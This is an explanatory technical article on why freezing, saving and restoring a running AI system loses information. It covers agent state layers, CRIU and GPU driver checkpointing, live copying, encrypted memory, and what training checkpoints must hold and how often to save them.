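# Why it is hard to freeze, save and restore a running AI system without losing information

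## What a running AI system consists of and what it means to save it

A running AI system is a set of computer programs that use a trained model to answer questions or carry out work. Its state is everything that determines what it will do next, given the same inputs. Besides the model, this includes the conversation so far, unfinished calculations in memory, documents on a disk, programs in the background, messages in transit between computers, and records at other companies. Saving the system without loss means recording all of that state and being able to rebuild it later. Much of the difficulty is that the state is spread across many places, and no single program can read them all at the same moment.

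A process is a running program. It keeps its working data in memory, which is fast storage that loses its contents when the process ends or the power fails, while files on a disk survive both. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel and has its own memory. Large models usually run on GPUs. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes likely next tokens one after another.

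On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, and the program that runs the loop is the harness. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, reads the reply, carries out any command in it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on saving the computers that agents work on, calls one such exchange a turn. The commands usually run in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine with its own files and programs, which limits the damage a bad command can do elsewhere. A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a stored record of some or all of a system's state at one point in its run. Restoring means rebuilding a running system from a checkpoint.

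### A coding agent at 14:05

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to find out why its online shop charges the wrong tax. The model runs on a GPU server, the harness on an ordinary server, and the sandbox, which holds a copy of the shop's code, on a third. The main agent has started two subagents, which do part of its work, each on its own server. One runs tests and the other searches old error reports. The company has also approved one payment of $40, through a payment service, for a table of tax rates. At 14:05, the main agent has edited three files, and a trial version of the shop is running in the background in the sandbox. The testing subagent has just sent its results and the harness has just sent the payment request, but neither message has arrived.

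This arrangement is ordinary. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten agent applications, also illustrates its subject with a coding agent whose model and sandbox run on separate servers. The example's state has eight layers.

| Layer | In the example | Where it lives | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's learned numbers | GPU memory, with a copy on disk | As long as someone keeps the file |
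| KV cache | Intermediate results for the text so far | GPU memory, sometimes ordinary memory | Often minutes |
| Conversation and harness state | Messages, tool results, the approval to pay, the position in the loop | The harness's memory or a separate log | Until the harness stops, unless a log holds it |
| Process memory | The trial shop and its test orders | Memory of the sandbox's server | Until the process ends |
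| Files | Edited code, installed packages | The sandbox's disk | Until someone deletes the sandbox |
| Open connections | The harness's link to the payment service | Partly at each end | Until one end closes it or gives up waiting |
| Messages in transit | The test results, the payment request | The network and its buffers | Usually a fraction of a second, longer in a queue |
| State at other companies | The payment record, the account balance | The provider's servers | As long as the provider decides |

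Each subagent has its own conversation, KV cache, processes and files, so several of these rows occur three times.

The KV cache stores the model's intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache can grow to gigabytes in a long session, but Chang and colleagues class it as state that an operator may discard, because the software can rebuild it from the text, though this takes time. According to *Prompt caching*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, cached text lasts five minutes by default, or one hour at a higher price, and each use renews that period. An agent left idle for longer will normally lose its cache.

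Nobody can recompute the conversation in that way. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic's engineers, while building a hosted agent service, first put the harness, the sandbox and the session record in one container, and lost the session when the container failed. They then moved the record to a log outside the container, so that a new harness could resume from the last event. Such a log can restore only what was written to it. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text the model can process at once, the harness may replace older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. The original messages then survive only if the harness has stored them elsewhere.

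Inside the sandbox, the operating system determines how long data lasts. *Quine* (2026), which runs each agent as an ordinary Unix process, distinguishes memory that vanishes when the process exits, environment variables (short settings) that a process passes to its children as copies, and files that persist. Memory use also varies widely. Chang and colleagues measured a median peak of about 0.8 GB per sandbox and a maximum of 28 GB, which occurred while programs were compiling and running tests. Much of the memory in use at that peak holds temporary data, so an operator who waits for the compiler to finish has far less to save.

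A complete copy of the sandbox can still lack things the agent uses. Some folders that appear to be on its disk are links to a storage company, and OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, the documentation for its agent toolkit, warns that snapshots skip them. Anthropic keeps the access tokens for outside tools in a vault that the sandbox cannot reach. This protects the tokens from theft, but it also means that a copy of the sandbox does not include them.

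The remaining layers lie between machines or beyond the company's control. Both ends of a connection keep track of what they have sent and received, so copying one end saves only part of the connection's state. A message in transit is in neither the sender's memory nor the receiver's. If an operator records the testing subagent just after it sends its results, and the main agent just before they arrive, the results appear in neither record. In their paper on *Planarian*, a system for undoing agents' actions, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that state held by an outside service, such as the payment service, belongs to the provider, and that an agent can read or change it only through the provider's interface. The company can request a list of its payments, but it cannot copy the service's database or restore last week's version.

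Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, a security study of agent checkpoints, put this into a formal model. Let P be all the parts of the system that change state independently, such as the main agent, each subagent and the sandbox's files. Let K be the parts a checkpoint covers and W the outside world. The edge of K is the recovery boundary. If an operator takes a checkpoint at time c and restores it at time r, the result combines three things:

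- K as it stood at time c
- the rest of P in whatever condition it happens to be: still running, restarted from an earlier state or rebuilt from another source
- W as it stands at time r

Even if K covers the whole of P, W has changed in the meantime. The model does not represent messages in transit separately. This simplification suits agent products because most of them save between steps.

### Ending, freezing, pausing and checkpointing

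When a process is terminated, the operating system takes back its memory, and only what the process wrote to files or sent elsewhere remains. Freezing a process halts its execution but keeps its state in memory. A frozen trial shop still holds its test orders and can continue from the next instruction, but a power cut would destroy the orders because freezing writes nothing to disk. Other systems also keep running during a freeze. The payment service completes the payment, and a database may close a connection that has gone silent.

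"Pausing" is a looser term, which in product documentation generally means suspending an agent's work with the intention of continuing it. What survives depends on the product. Daytona, a company that provides sandboxes, deletes a sandbox by default when its session shuts down, unless the developer has chosen to pause it instead. On resuming, the software looks for the old sandbox by its identifier. If that sandbox has expired, the software creates a new one from the same configuration, so a developer who does not check may not notice that the old one is gone. Chang and colleagues found production sessions that waited minutes to hours between steps while still holding state. Operators lose that state if they treat the sessions as finished, but waste memory if they treat them as active.

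Checkpointing saves a separate record of a running system and lets the system carry on. It often involves a short freeze. E2B, another sandbox provider, briefly halts a sandbox while copying its files and memory, then lets it continue. Customers can start several new sandboxes from one snapshot. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, avoids halting work in progress by waiting for the current turn to end, according to the institute's *Agent Checkpointing*. A ten-minute command therefore delays the next checkpoint until it finishes. At 14:05 in the example, Inspect would wait for the payment call to return before saving anything.

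A rollback restores a system to an earlier checkpoint after its state has changed. Developers also speak of resuming a system, but they have no agreed definition of the term. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which tests the saving and resuming functions of agent frameworks, reports that three major frameworks document incompatible definitions, and that two of them break their own stated or implied rules.

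### Three standards of a lossless restore

Bit-identical state sounds like the strictest standard. It means that every bit the checkpoint covers has the same value after the restore. Engineers can check this with a hash, a short value computed from the data that almost certainly changes if any bit does. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, checks state hashes, database values and recorded tool outputs before it lets the model act. Such checks cover only what is inside the recovery boundary.

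A different requirement is the same future behaviour, meaning that for every sequence of inputs, the restored system gives the outputs that the uninterrupted one would have given. For systems that make random choices, a weaker version requires only the same outputs with the same probabilities. Differences in bits that never influence an output don't matter under this requirement, but differences in anything outside the boundary that influences an output do. *Relic* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, separates restoring the state from continuing to run. It first loads a checkpoint and verifies it without taking a step, and only then continues with new calls to the model. *SecondChance* also separates restoring from replaying, because a replay can diverge, for example when a command depends on the network.

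The third standard requires that the restored system can finish the task. It may take different steps, as long as the result is correct and those steps do no damage.

A restore can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose an operator copies the example's conversation and sandbox just before the payment request leaves, and the server fails a minute later, after the payment has gone through. The restored copy matches bit for bit, so it meets the first standard. The restored agent finds a purchase that is approved but unpaid, and pays another $40. It has arguably met the second standard too, since the original agent also went on to pay from that state, but it has not done the task correctly. Wu and colleagues produced this kind of double payment in *Safe to Resume?* with LangGraph, a framework for agent workflows. LangGraph saves only after a step is complete, and the payment and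 the check of its receipt formed a single step. A failure during the receipt check therefore sent the workflow back to its state before the payment.

If the operator saves everything except the KV cache, the state is no longer bit-identical, but the agent behaves as before if the software rebuilds the cache correctly. Anthropic states that using its cache does not change responses. If the operator saves the conversation and the files but no process memory, the trial shop is no longer running, and the agent's next attempt to open its page returns an error that the original agent would not have seen. A capable agent may restart the shop and still finish the task.

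In *Crab*, Wu and colleagues measured how often an agent can still finish a task when only part of its state is restored. They took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had completed in a clean run and caused one failure at a random point in each. After the partial restore, they continued either by replaying the recorded run or with a live model. Replay is the stricter test of the environment, because old commands work only if the machine responds much as it did before. With only the conversation restored, replay completed 6% of the tasks and the live model 28%, which is consistent with the model repairing some of what was missing. With the files restored as well, replay completed 48%, but the live model only 34%. The researchers suggest that a live model that notices missing state takes corrective steps that disturb the run further. The 14-point gap is only seven tasks with a single model,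 so it is weak evidence that restoring files helps a live model less than a replay. There is much stronger evidence that restoring the conversation and files is often not enough, because starting again from the beginning completed every task, at 1.55 times the median duration with the live model.

### What people want checkpoints for

Crash recovery is perhaps the most common reason to save a running system. Coding tasks in the study by Chang and colleagues often ran for more than ten minutes and research tasks for several hours. Longer tasks are more likely to fail partway, and restarting them repeats more work. The third standard is usually enough for crash recovery. Inspect saves the agent's messages, chosen folders and the history of events, but the agent has to handle the loss of running programs and open connections.

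Moving work between machines depends more on the live state. Cloud companies rent out "spot" machines cheaply but can take them back at short notice. A task moved off such a machine should resume elsewhere with little interruption, so saving its running processes matters, and copying the KV cache may be worthwhile to save time. A single checkpoint taken when the warning arrives is enough.

Undoing a mistake requires an older checkpoint, often one of several, and may also require changes to other companies' systems. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report about the corrections. If the user restores only the files, the report no longer agrees with the database. An agent that keeps the whole conversation after an undo may act as if the undone changes were still in place, but one that loses the conversation may repeat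 the plan that failed. A good undo therefore deliberately leaves the agent's information newer than the rest of the state. *Planarian* restores the earlier files and processes but gives the agent a description of the restored state and of what happened in earlier attempts.

An investigator who wants to know why the agent paid twice needs a record of what happened more than a system that can run again. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a log of every model call, tool call and result, from which an engineer can reconstruct a run at any point. Such a log would not show data that the trial shop held in memory but never printed. To see that data, the investigator needs a copy of the process's memory, made before anyone ends the process. It matters that the copy is bit-identical because it serves as evidence.

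Keeping a retired system requires the weights, the software that runs them, and the instructions and tools the model used. Open connections and the KV cache are almost useless years later. The weights are the layer a customer is least likely to have. Anthropic's price list marks Claude Opus 4 as retired except on Google Cloud. A company that built an agent on such a model could keep every file and message but still be unable to run the agent once the last provider withdrew the model.

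## Freezing and copying the processes on one machine

To save a single process, an operator has to stop it, read out everything the operating system keeps for it, and later build a new process with the same contents. On Linux, operators can do this with CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), an open-source program that can save other programs without changing their code. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most widely used tool of its kind. On its own, CRIU can save a process that runs only on the server's main processor (the CPU), such as the trial shop in the coding agent's sandbox. The process that runs the model is harder to save, because most of its state is in the GPU's memory. CRIU can't reach that memory without help from the GPU's driver, the software through which programs control the chip.

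### Saving a process that uses only the CPU

Suppose the trial shop consists of a web server and a small database, each with several threads. A thread is one sequence of instructions, and all the threads of a process share its memory. CRIU saves the shop in five steps:

1. It halts every thread through ptrace, the Linux interface that debuggers use. All of them must stop before the copying starts, because a running thread could change memory that CRIU has already copied, or start a process that CRIU has not counted.
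2. It records each thread's registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor. They hold the values the thread is working on and the address of its next instruction.
3. It copies the memory in pages, usually of 4 KB each. Some details are visible only from inside a process, so CRIU temporarily inserts a small piece of its own code and runs it there. It skips pages that are unchanged copies of program files on disk.
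4. It records the open files and the sockets, which are the process's ends of its connections. For a file, it notes the path and the position the process had reached. For a network connection, it notes the addresses, the counters that keep the data in order and any data waiting in the buffers.
5. It writes the result to disk as a set of image files, then ends the processes or lets them continue.

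To restore the shop, CRIU creates new processes with the old identification numbers, reopens the files, rebuilds the sockets and puts every page back at its old address. The addresses have to match because programs store them as data. An entry in a list, for example, may hold the address of the next entry. CRIU loads the registers last, and each thread then continues from the instruction where it stopped.

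The image normally leaves out the contents of open files. If someone edits a file after the checkpoint, the restored process continues from its old position in the changed file. CRIU will not restore the process if the file's size has changed, but it does not detect edits to a data file that leave the size the same. Podman, a program that runs containers, therefore saves files as well. A container's files consist of read-only layers with one writable layer on top, so Podman needs to copy only the writable layer, which it does while the processes are still frozen.

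CRIU can rebuild the shop's end of a connection to another machine, but the connection works only if the restored shop has the same network address and the other machine has not closed its end. If the shop is restored the same evening, a database on the local network may still have the connection open, but a payment service will probably have closed it within minutes.

### Adding the GPU

The CPU part of a program sends the GPU small programs called kernels, each of which might do a single matrix multiplication, and usually continues without waiting for the results. If an operator halts only the CPU threads, the GPU keeps running the kernels in its queue and changing its memory.

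Before GPU makers offered checkpoint functions, researchers placed a library between the program and the driver to intercept and log every call. To restore the program, their software repeated the logged calls on a new GPU. Stoyanov and colleagues list several problems with this approach. Every call becomes slower, developers must rebuild many programs before the library can intercept their calls, and repeating the calls can produce a different state when the operations are not deterministic. They measured the slowdown for only one such system, Cricket, using a tiny neural network with 50 hidden units. Each kernel in such a small network finishes almost at once, so the fixed time needed to intercept a call takes up a much larger share of the running time than it would in a large language model.

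NVIDIA has since built checkpoint functions into the driver for CUDA, its interface for programming GPUs, along with a command-line tool called cuda-checkpoint. CRIUgpu, which Stoyanov and colleagues contributed to CRIU 4.0, combines this tool with CRIU's own procedure:

1. The driver locks the process's CUDA calls, so that it can send no new work, and waits for the work already on the GPU to finish.
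2. CRIU halts the CPU threads through ptrace.
3. The driver copies the GPU's memory into host memory, which is the server's ordinary memory.
4. The driver releases the GPU, and other programs can use it.
5. CRIU saves the process as it would save the trial shop, because the GPU's data is now part of the process's ordinary memory.

A restore reverses this order. CRIU rebuilds the process, the driver moves the data back to its old addresses on a GPU and recreates objects such as the command queues, and then the calls are unlocked. *CUDA Checkpointing*, NVIDIA's reference page for these functions, defines matching states. A process goes from running to locked to checkpointed, then back through locked to running.

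NVIDIA's driver waits for running kernels to finish, so it never has to save a half-finished calculation. AMD's driver interrupts kernels partway and saves their intermediate state along with the queues and memory buffers. CRIUgpu supports both companies' chips, but Stoyanov and colleagues tested it on AMD's chips with only eleven small scientific programs, none of them a language model.

By default, CRIUgpu waits up to ten seconds for the lock. If a kernel runs longer than that, CRIUgpu abandons the checkpoint and tries to return every task to its original state. This default is sensible for routine checkpoints, but it is a problem for an investigator who wants to copy a program because its GPU work has stopped making progress.

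### Why the lock comes before the freeze

Operators often freeze a container with the freezer cgroup, a Linux feature that halts a group of processes. If they do this before locking the GPU, cuda-checkpoint hangs until someone unfreezes the process, because the lock is carried out by a driver thread inside the process, and that thread is frozen too.

Locking the GPU while the CPU threads keep running causes a different failure. Stoyanov and colleagues give the example of Ollama, a program for running language models, which detects unresponsive GPU tasks and restarts them. Because a locked task is also unresponsive, Ollama may start a replacement in the middle of the checkpoint. The image would then combine the old task's memory with CPU threads that have already abandoned that task.

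CRIUgpu avoids both failures by locking the GPU immediately before it halts the CPU threads, and by copying GPU memory only after the GPU and the threads have stopped. To make the copy, it wakes the driver's own thread in the process and leaves the others halted.

If the container is already frozen when the checkpoint begins, CRIUgpu has to unfreeze it, take the lock and halt it again through ptrace. Afterwards it leaves the container frozen so that Podman can copy the files. The program can run briefly during this procedure. That rarely matters for crash recovery, but an operator who froze an agent to stop it from doing something should cut its network access before taking the checkpoint.

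### How long a full checkpoint takes

Stoyanov and colleagues measured CRIUgpu on several models during training, repeating each experiment ten times. The largest was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, running on one NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU. The process used 54 GB of GPU memory. Saving it took 77 seconds on average and restoring it took 39. GPU memory made up about 97% of the checkpoint.

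Suspending the program took 27 of the 77 seconds. The CPU threads then stayed frozen for another 51 seconds, and CRIU spent 47 of those writing memory to disk. Most of the suspension time probably went to copying GPU memory. The researchers timed that copy separately for GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model whose training still filled 58 GB. The copy took about 28 of the 30 seconds of suspension, and the lock took half a second.

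Neither step seems close to a physical limit. Copying 58 GB in 28 seconds is about 2 GB per second, while the PCIe link between an H100 and its server has a nominal capacity of roughly 60 GB per second. Finn, in *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts*, an engineering post from Doubleword, also found that cuda-checkpoint's transfers use far less than the link's capacity. The servers in the CRIUgpu tests had hard disks, so faster storage should shorten the writing step as well.

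The same researchers then trained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, on one, two and four A100s, the GPU generation before the H100.

| GPUs | Checkpoint size | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 GB | 13 s | 8 s |
| 2 | 20.5 GB | 26 s | 17 s |
| 4 | 41.0 GB | 55 s | 35 s |

Each GPU held its own copy of the model, so doubling the number of GPUs doubled the amount of data and roughly doubled the time. Stoyanov and colleagues present this as good scaling, but it also means that a larger server is paused for longer. At the rate of the Llama experiment, a server with eight H100s, each with 54 GB in use, would need about ten minutes and more than 430 GB of free host memory.

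CRIU and the driver also make checkpoints larger than necessary, because they cannot distinguish the data a process needs from the rest of its memory and so copy everything. At four bytes each, the weights of GPT-2 Small fill about 0.5 GB, but the checkpoint for one GPU is twenty times as large. The rest includes values the training software needs, intermediate results it could recompute, and probably memory it had reserved but was not using.

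Stoyanov and colleagues describe the restore as deterministic based on its design, since the CPU and GPU are both at rest during the copy and nothing has to be replayed. They measured times and sizes but did not report a test in which a restored training run and an uninterrupted one reached identical results. The driver's code is closed, and Finn notes that NVIDIA documents the checkpoint feature but not how it works, so outsiders have to rely largely on testing to check whether the driver saves everything.

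### Which machine can take the restored process

A restored process still depends on the features of its original hardware. Many programs check which instructions the CPU supports only once, at startup, and choose their fastest compatible code. A restored copy does not repeat the check, so if it is moved to an older CPU that lacks some of the instructions it uses, it crashes when it first tries to run one, possibly hours after the restore.

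The requirements for GPUs are stricter. In the version that Stoyanov and colleagues tested, a checkpoint could resume only on a server with the same number and type of GPUs, so a checkpoint from a server with four A100s needed another server with four A100s. With AMD GPUs, the number, type, memory size and connections between GPUs must all match, though CRIU's AMD plugin can translate the identifiers of individual GPUs.

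NVIDIA has relaxed some of these limits. When it introduced cuda-checkpoint in 2024, the tool worked only on single processes and could not move a process to a different GPU. NVIDIA's current driver interface lets an operator assign each old GPU a new one, if the new one has the same type of chip and enough memory. The list of assignments must include every GPU in the checkpoint, so an operator still cannot restore a four-GPU job on two GPUs. The checkpoint functions work only on Linux.

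An operator can now also keep GPU data out of host memory. The driver can let a separate program copy GPU memory to a chosen storage location. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Features Archive*, cuda-checkpoint itself has been able to write to persistent storage since CUDA 13.4. Avoiding host memory helps with the eight-GPU server above, which might not have 430 GB to spare.

A larger gap was that cuda-checkpoint did not support NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs within and across machines, when Stoyanov and colleagues wrote their paper in February 2025. They expected a later driver to add support. Training and serving software for large models generally depends on NCCL, so CRIUgpu could save a job on several GPUs in one server only if the job did not use the library. A job on many servers also needs a way to stop them all at compatible moments. NVIDIA's more recent work still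 concentrates on simpler cases. Dynamo Snapshot, introduced in May 2026, uses CRIU and cuda-checkpoint to start model servers quickly. NVIDIA described it as an early prototype and gave results for single-GPU workloads.

Dynamo Snapshot saves a server once, after it has loaded the weights and finished preparing, and starts further copies from that image. NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers*, the tool's documentation, gives about ten seconds for such a start, against about a minute normally. NVIDIA also reports starting gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in under five seconds, 21 times faster than before. These are the company's own figures for a favourable case. Part of the gain comes from unmapping the memory for the KV cache, which loses nothing on a newly started server because it has no conversations yet, but a server in the middle of an answer would have to rebuild its cache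 from the text.

### Copying while the program runs

A program that answers customers cannot easily stop for a minute. Operators can shorten the pause by copying most of the program's memory while it runs. They first copy all of the memory, then repeatedly copy whatever has changed since the previous copy, until few changes remain. Then they pause the program and copy the rest.

Let M be the amount of memory, B the speed of copying and D the rate at which the program changes memory that the last round had copied. The first round takes M/B seconds, during which the program changes D × M/B of its memory. The next round has to copy only that amount, so it takes D/B times as long as the first, and the program changes proportionally less. After n rounds, the amount still to copy is

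M × (D/B)^n

With M = 64 GB, B = 10 GB/s and D = 4 GB/s, each round reduces the amount left to copy to 40% of what it was. The remainder falls from 64 GB to 25.6, then 10.2, 4.1, 1.6 and, after five rounds, 0.66 GB. If the operator halts the program at that point, the final copy takes 0.07 seconds, compared with 6.4 seconds if the program had been halted from the start. However, the whole procedure takes 10.6 seconds and moves 106 GB of data instead of 64 GB.

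If D is 12 GB/s, the method fails. During the first 6.4-second round, the program makes 76.8 GB of changes, more than its entire 64 GB of memory. All of that memory may be out of date when the round ends, and further rounds don't help. The operator then has to slow the program down, find a faster link or accept the full 6.4-second pause.

The formula assumes that a program spreads its changes evenly across memory, which real programs seldom do. If a program keeps rewriting the same 2 GB, about 2 GB will be out of date after every round, however fast it writes, and the stop will last 0.2 seconds. Repeated copying works well for a server that answers requests, because its weights stay the same and only the KV cache and some working memory change. Training is harder to copy this way because each step changes the weights and the optimizer state (running averages kept for each weight), leaving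 a large part of the memory out of date.

Copy-on-write avoids this race. The operator briefly stops the program and marks all its memory as protected, then lets it continue while the memory is copied in the background. Before the program changes a protected page, the system saves the old version for the checkpoint. It does this at most once per page, so the copy always finishes, even if the program changes memory faster than the link can carry it. This needs extra memory, in the worst case as much as the program itself uses. Copy-on-write records the program as it was at the start of the copy, while repeated copying records it as it is at the end. Copy-on-write is therefore better suited to backups, which can be a few seconds old, than to moving a program to another server, which requires its latest state.

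### Why this is harder on a GPU

On a CPU, the processor sets a marker called a dirty bit when a program writes to a page of memory, and the operating system can intercept writes to protected pages. GPU programs bypass the operating system for speed, and Huang, Wei and colleagues (2024) report in *PARALLELGPUOS* that GPU hardware has neither dirty bits nor copy-on-write. A tool that copies GPU memory during a run therefore has no simple way to detect which parts have changed.

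Huang and colleagues built a system, now called PhoenixOS, that tracks how GPU programs use memory. A GPU program divides its memory into buffers, and each kernel uses only a few of them, perhaps two out of a thousand. The command that starts a kernel normally lists the buffers the kernel will use. PhoenixOS intercepts every such command and records which buffers the kernel reads and which it writes.

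To take a checkpoint, PhoenixOS stops the program for less than a millisecond, then lets it continue while copying the buffers in the background. Before a kernel starts, PhoenixOS checks whether the kernel will write to a buffer that has not been fully copied, and if so, saves the old contents first. To move a program to another server, it tracks which buffers have changed since they were last copied and sends those again. It also speeds up restoring by letting each kernel start as soon as its buffers have arrived, while the others are still loading.

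This works only if PhoenixOS identifies the buffers correctly. The documentation for NVIDIA's libraries describes what each kernel reads and writes, and these kernels made up as much as 95% of those in the workloads tested. For the rest, PhoenixOS guesses from the command. A guess could be wrong if, for example, the data a kernel reads contains the address of another buffer. During a checkpoint or restore, PhoenixOS therefore runs modified versions of the kernels it guessed about, which check the guesses, and it switches to a slower method if a guess was wrong. Huang and colleagues saw no wrong guesses in their tests, which included training, language models and reinforcement learning.

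In tests on an A100, PhoenixOS interrupted a running Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights for 0.4 seconds while moving it to another machine, compared with 7.9 seconds for systems that halt the program for the whole copy. With PhoenixOS, training with regular checkpoints also processed 1.3 to 3.6 times as much data in the same time, and programs started up to 82% faster. Programs start faster partly because copying is faster, and partly because PhoenixOS keeps a supply of GPU contexts ready. A GPU context is the settings and queues that a process needs before it can run any kernel. In the older systems, setting up the GPU for a new process took 50–83% of the restore time.

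PhoenixOS brings back the interception that CRIUgpu removed. CRIUgpu lets a program run at full speed between checkpoints but stops it for the whole of each one. PhoenixOS makes these stops much shorter, but its interception layer has to interpret every command to the GPU and be updated as NVIDIA's software changes. An operator who saves a job once before maintenance has little reason to accept that complexity. It is more attractive for a training run with frequent checkpoints or a service that has to move without a noticeable break.

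Later work also reduces the amount of data saved. In *GPU Checkpoint/Restore Made Fast and Lightweight*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) saved only what had changed since the previous checkpoint, which made checkpoints 86.6% smaller and reduced the delay by 43.8%.

### Encrypted memory

All these methods work only if the software taking the checkpoint can read the program's memory. Confidential computing blocks that access so that customers can process secret data on rented servers. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the cloud company's software cannot obtain. The company can still halt the machine, because it controls when the machine gets processor time. But if it copies the memory from outside, it gets encrypted data that it can neither read nor simply load into another machine.

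GPU checkpoints do not work with NVIDIA's confidential computing, even when the customer requests them from inside the encrypted machine. In *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user who tried cuda-checkpoint reported the error "operation not supported". A respondent confirmed that neither checkpoints nor live migration worked and treated the question as a feature request. The respondent also warned that a dishonest cloud company could use migration to move a customer's data to a machine under its own control. Until NVIDIA adds support, the customer can run CRIU inside the encrypted machine for processes that use only the CPU, but the program that runs the model has to save its own GPU data.

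## Saving a model during training and during use

The people who write a training program know which data it needs, while a checkpoint tool that works through the GPU driver has to copy everything. Large training programs therefore usually save their own state, which Stoyanov and colleagues call application-level checkpointing. Between training steps, the program writes a short list of items to files and leaves out whatever it can recompute. For GPT-2 Small on four GPUs, these files would take less than 2 GB, compared with 41 GB for the driver-level checkpoint, partly because the four GPUs hold copies of the same model and only one copy needs to be saved.

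If the developers leave an item off the list, however, the restored program often runs without any error message but trains a different model.

### What an exact resume needs

In each step, a training program runs a batch of text through the model, measures the error in the model's predictions, and computes a gradient for every weight, which shows how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. A part of the program called the optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the weights and reduce the error. To resume after an interruption as if nothing had happened, the program needs six items.

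| Item | What it determines | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the model has learned | Training starts from nothing |
| Optimizer state | The size and direction of each weight's next change | The first updates are badly scaled, and the error may jump |
| Step count and learning-rate schedule | How far any update can move the weights | Updates are too large or too small for that stage |
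| Random-number states | Random choices, such as the order of shuffled data | Training works but takes a different path |
| Position in the data | Which text comes next | The model sees some text twice or never |
| Layout across GPUs | Which piece of the model each file holds | The program can't load the files, or puts pieces in the wrong place |

A small calculation shows why the optimizer state matters. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Leaving out minor corrections, it changes the weight by

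η × m / √v

where η is the learning rate. Suppose a weight's gradients swing between about −0.1 and +0.1 and average 0.01. Then m is 0.01 and √v is 0.1, so the weight moves by a tenth of η. If the program restores the weights but starts a new optimizer, Adam has only one gradient to average. Now m and √v are the same size, and the weight moves by the full η, ten times as far as before, in whatever direction that one gradient happened to point. Almost every weight in the model gets such a jolt at once.

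The step count matters because the learning rate changes during a run. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the learning rate for Llama 3.1 405B rose to its peak over the first 8,000 steps and was then set to fall to a hundredth of that peak over 1.2 million steps. If a restored program had lost its count near the end of that schedule, it would have raised the rate about a hundredfold within 8,000 steps and undone much of the fine adjustment. Meta also increased the batch size from 4 million to 16 million tokens during training, so losing the count could also have brought back the small batches.

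The saved position in the training data has to match the saved weights. If a program goes back 100 steps but its data loader does not, the restored model never sees the text from those steps, which is 1.6 billion tokens at 16 million tokens per step. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system at Meta that has to train on each batch exactly once. It writes the weights and optimizer state to permanent storage every 100 steps, but records the data position of every GPU at every step, which adds little overhead because the record is very small.

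Developers don't always save the same parts of a training run. Salpekar and colleagues list the model, the optimizer and the position in the training data as a GPU's state. In *FailBench*, a benchmark of recovery methods, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) save the model, the optimizer and the random-number states. Missing random-number states are particularly hard to notice, because the run continues normally without them and the model may turn out just as good.

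Engineers can test a list of what to save in a checkpoint by repeating part of a run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's engineers sometimes go back several steps after changing the training code and check that the error curve matches the earlier one bit for bit. A mismatch does not prove that something is missing from the checkpoint, because the order in which GPUs add numbers can also change the result.

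### How large a training checkpoint is

At 14 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B takes

405 billion × 14 bytes = 5.67 trillion bytes, or about 5.7 TB

Lockwood (2025) assumes the figure of 14 bytes in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* without breaking it down. One common arrangement that adds up to 14 uses 2 bytes for the weight in the compact format used for most calculations, 4 for a more precise copy that the optimizer updates, and 4 for each of Adam's two averages. Storing the averages in a smaller format reduces the total.

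Other figures are close. MLCommons, an industry group that runs computing benchmarks, uses a checkpoint of 5.29 TB for a model of this size. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a cluster with 504 GPUs, recorded about 1.3 TB per checkpoint, or 12.7 bytes per weight, for a model with 102 billion weights.

Most of this data is useful only for further training. In MLCommons's example of a model with a trillion weights, the optimizer state takes up 13.2 of the 15 TB. Someone who only wants to run Llama 3.1 405B needs just the compact weights, about 0.8 TB. A driver-level copy of all 16,384 GPUs that Meta used to train it, with 80 GB of memory each, could reach 1,300 TB, more than 200 times the size of Llama's training checkpoint.

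### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints take time away from training, while rare ones lose more work when something fails. Let δ be the time for which each checkpoint stops the training, T the time between checkpoints and M the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a fraction δ/T of the run. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints and destroys T/2 of work, which is a fraction T/(2M) of the run. The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, and that gives the Young/Daly rule:

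T = √(2 × δ × M)

Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, or about one every 186 minutes. If each checkpoint had stopped the run for 60 seconds, the best interval between checkpoints would have been √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. Each failure would then have lost about 9.6 minutes of work on average, or roughly 2,600 GPU-hours across 16,384 GPUs, and restarting the job would have taken further time.

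With these numbers, saving and lost work would each have taken about 5% of the run. But Meta reports that it spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, even after counting all its restarts, so its actual pauses were probably much shorter than a minute. At the best interval between saves, saving and lost work together take a fraction √(2δ/M) of the run, so making each pause a quarter as long halves that fraction.

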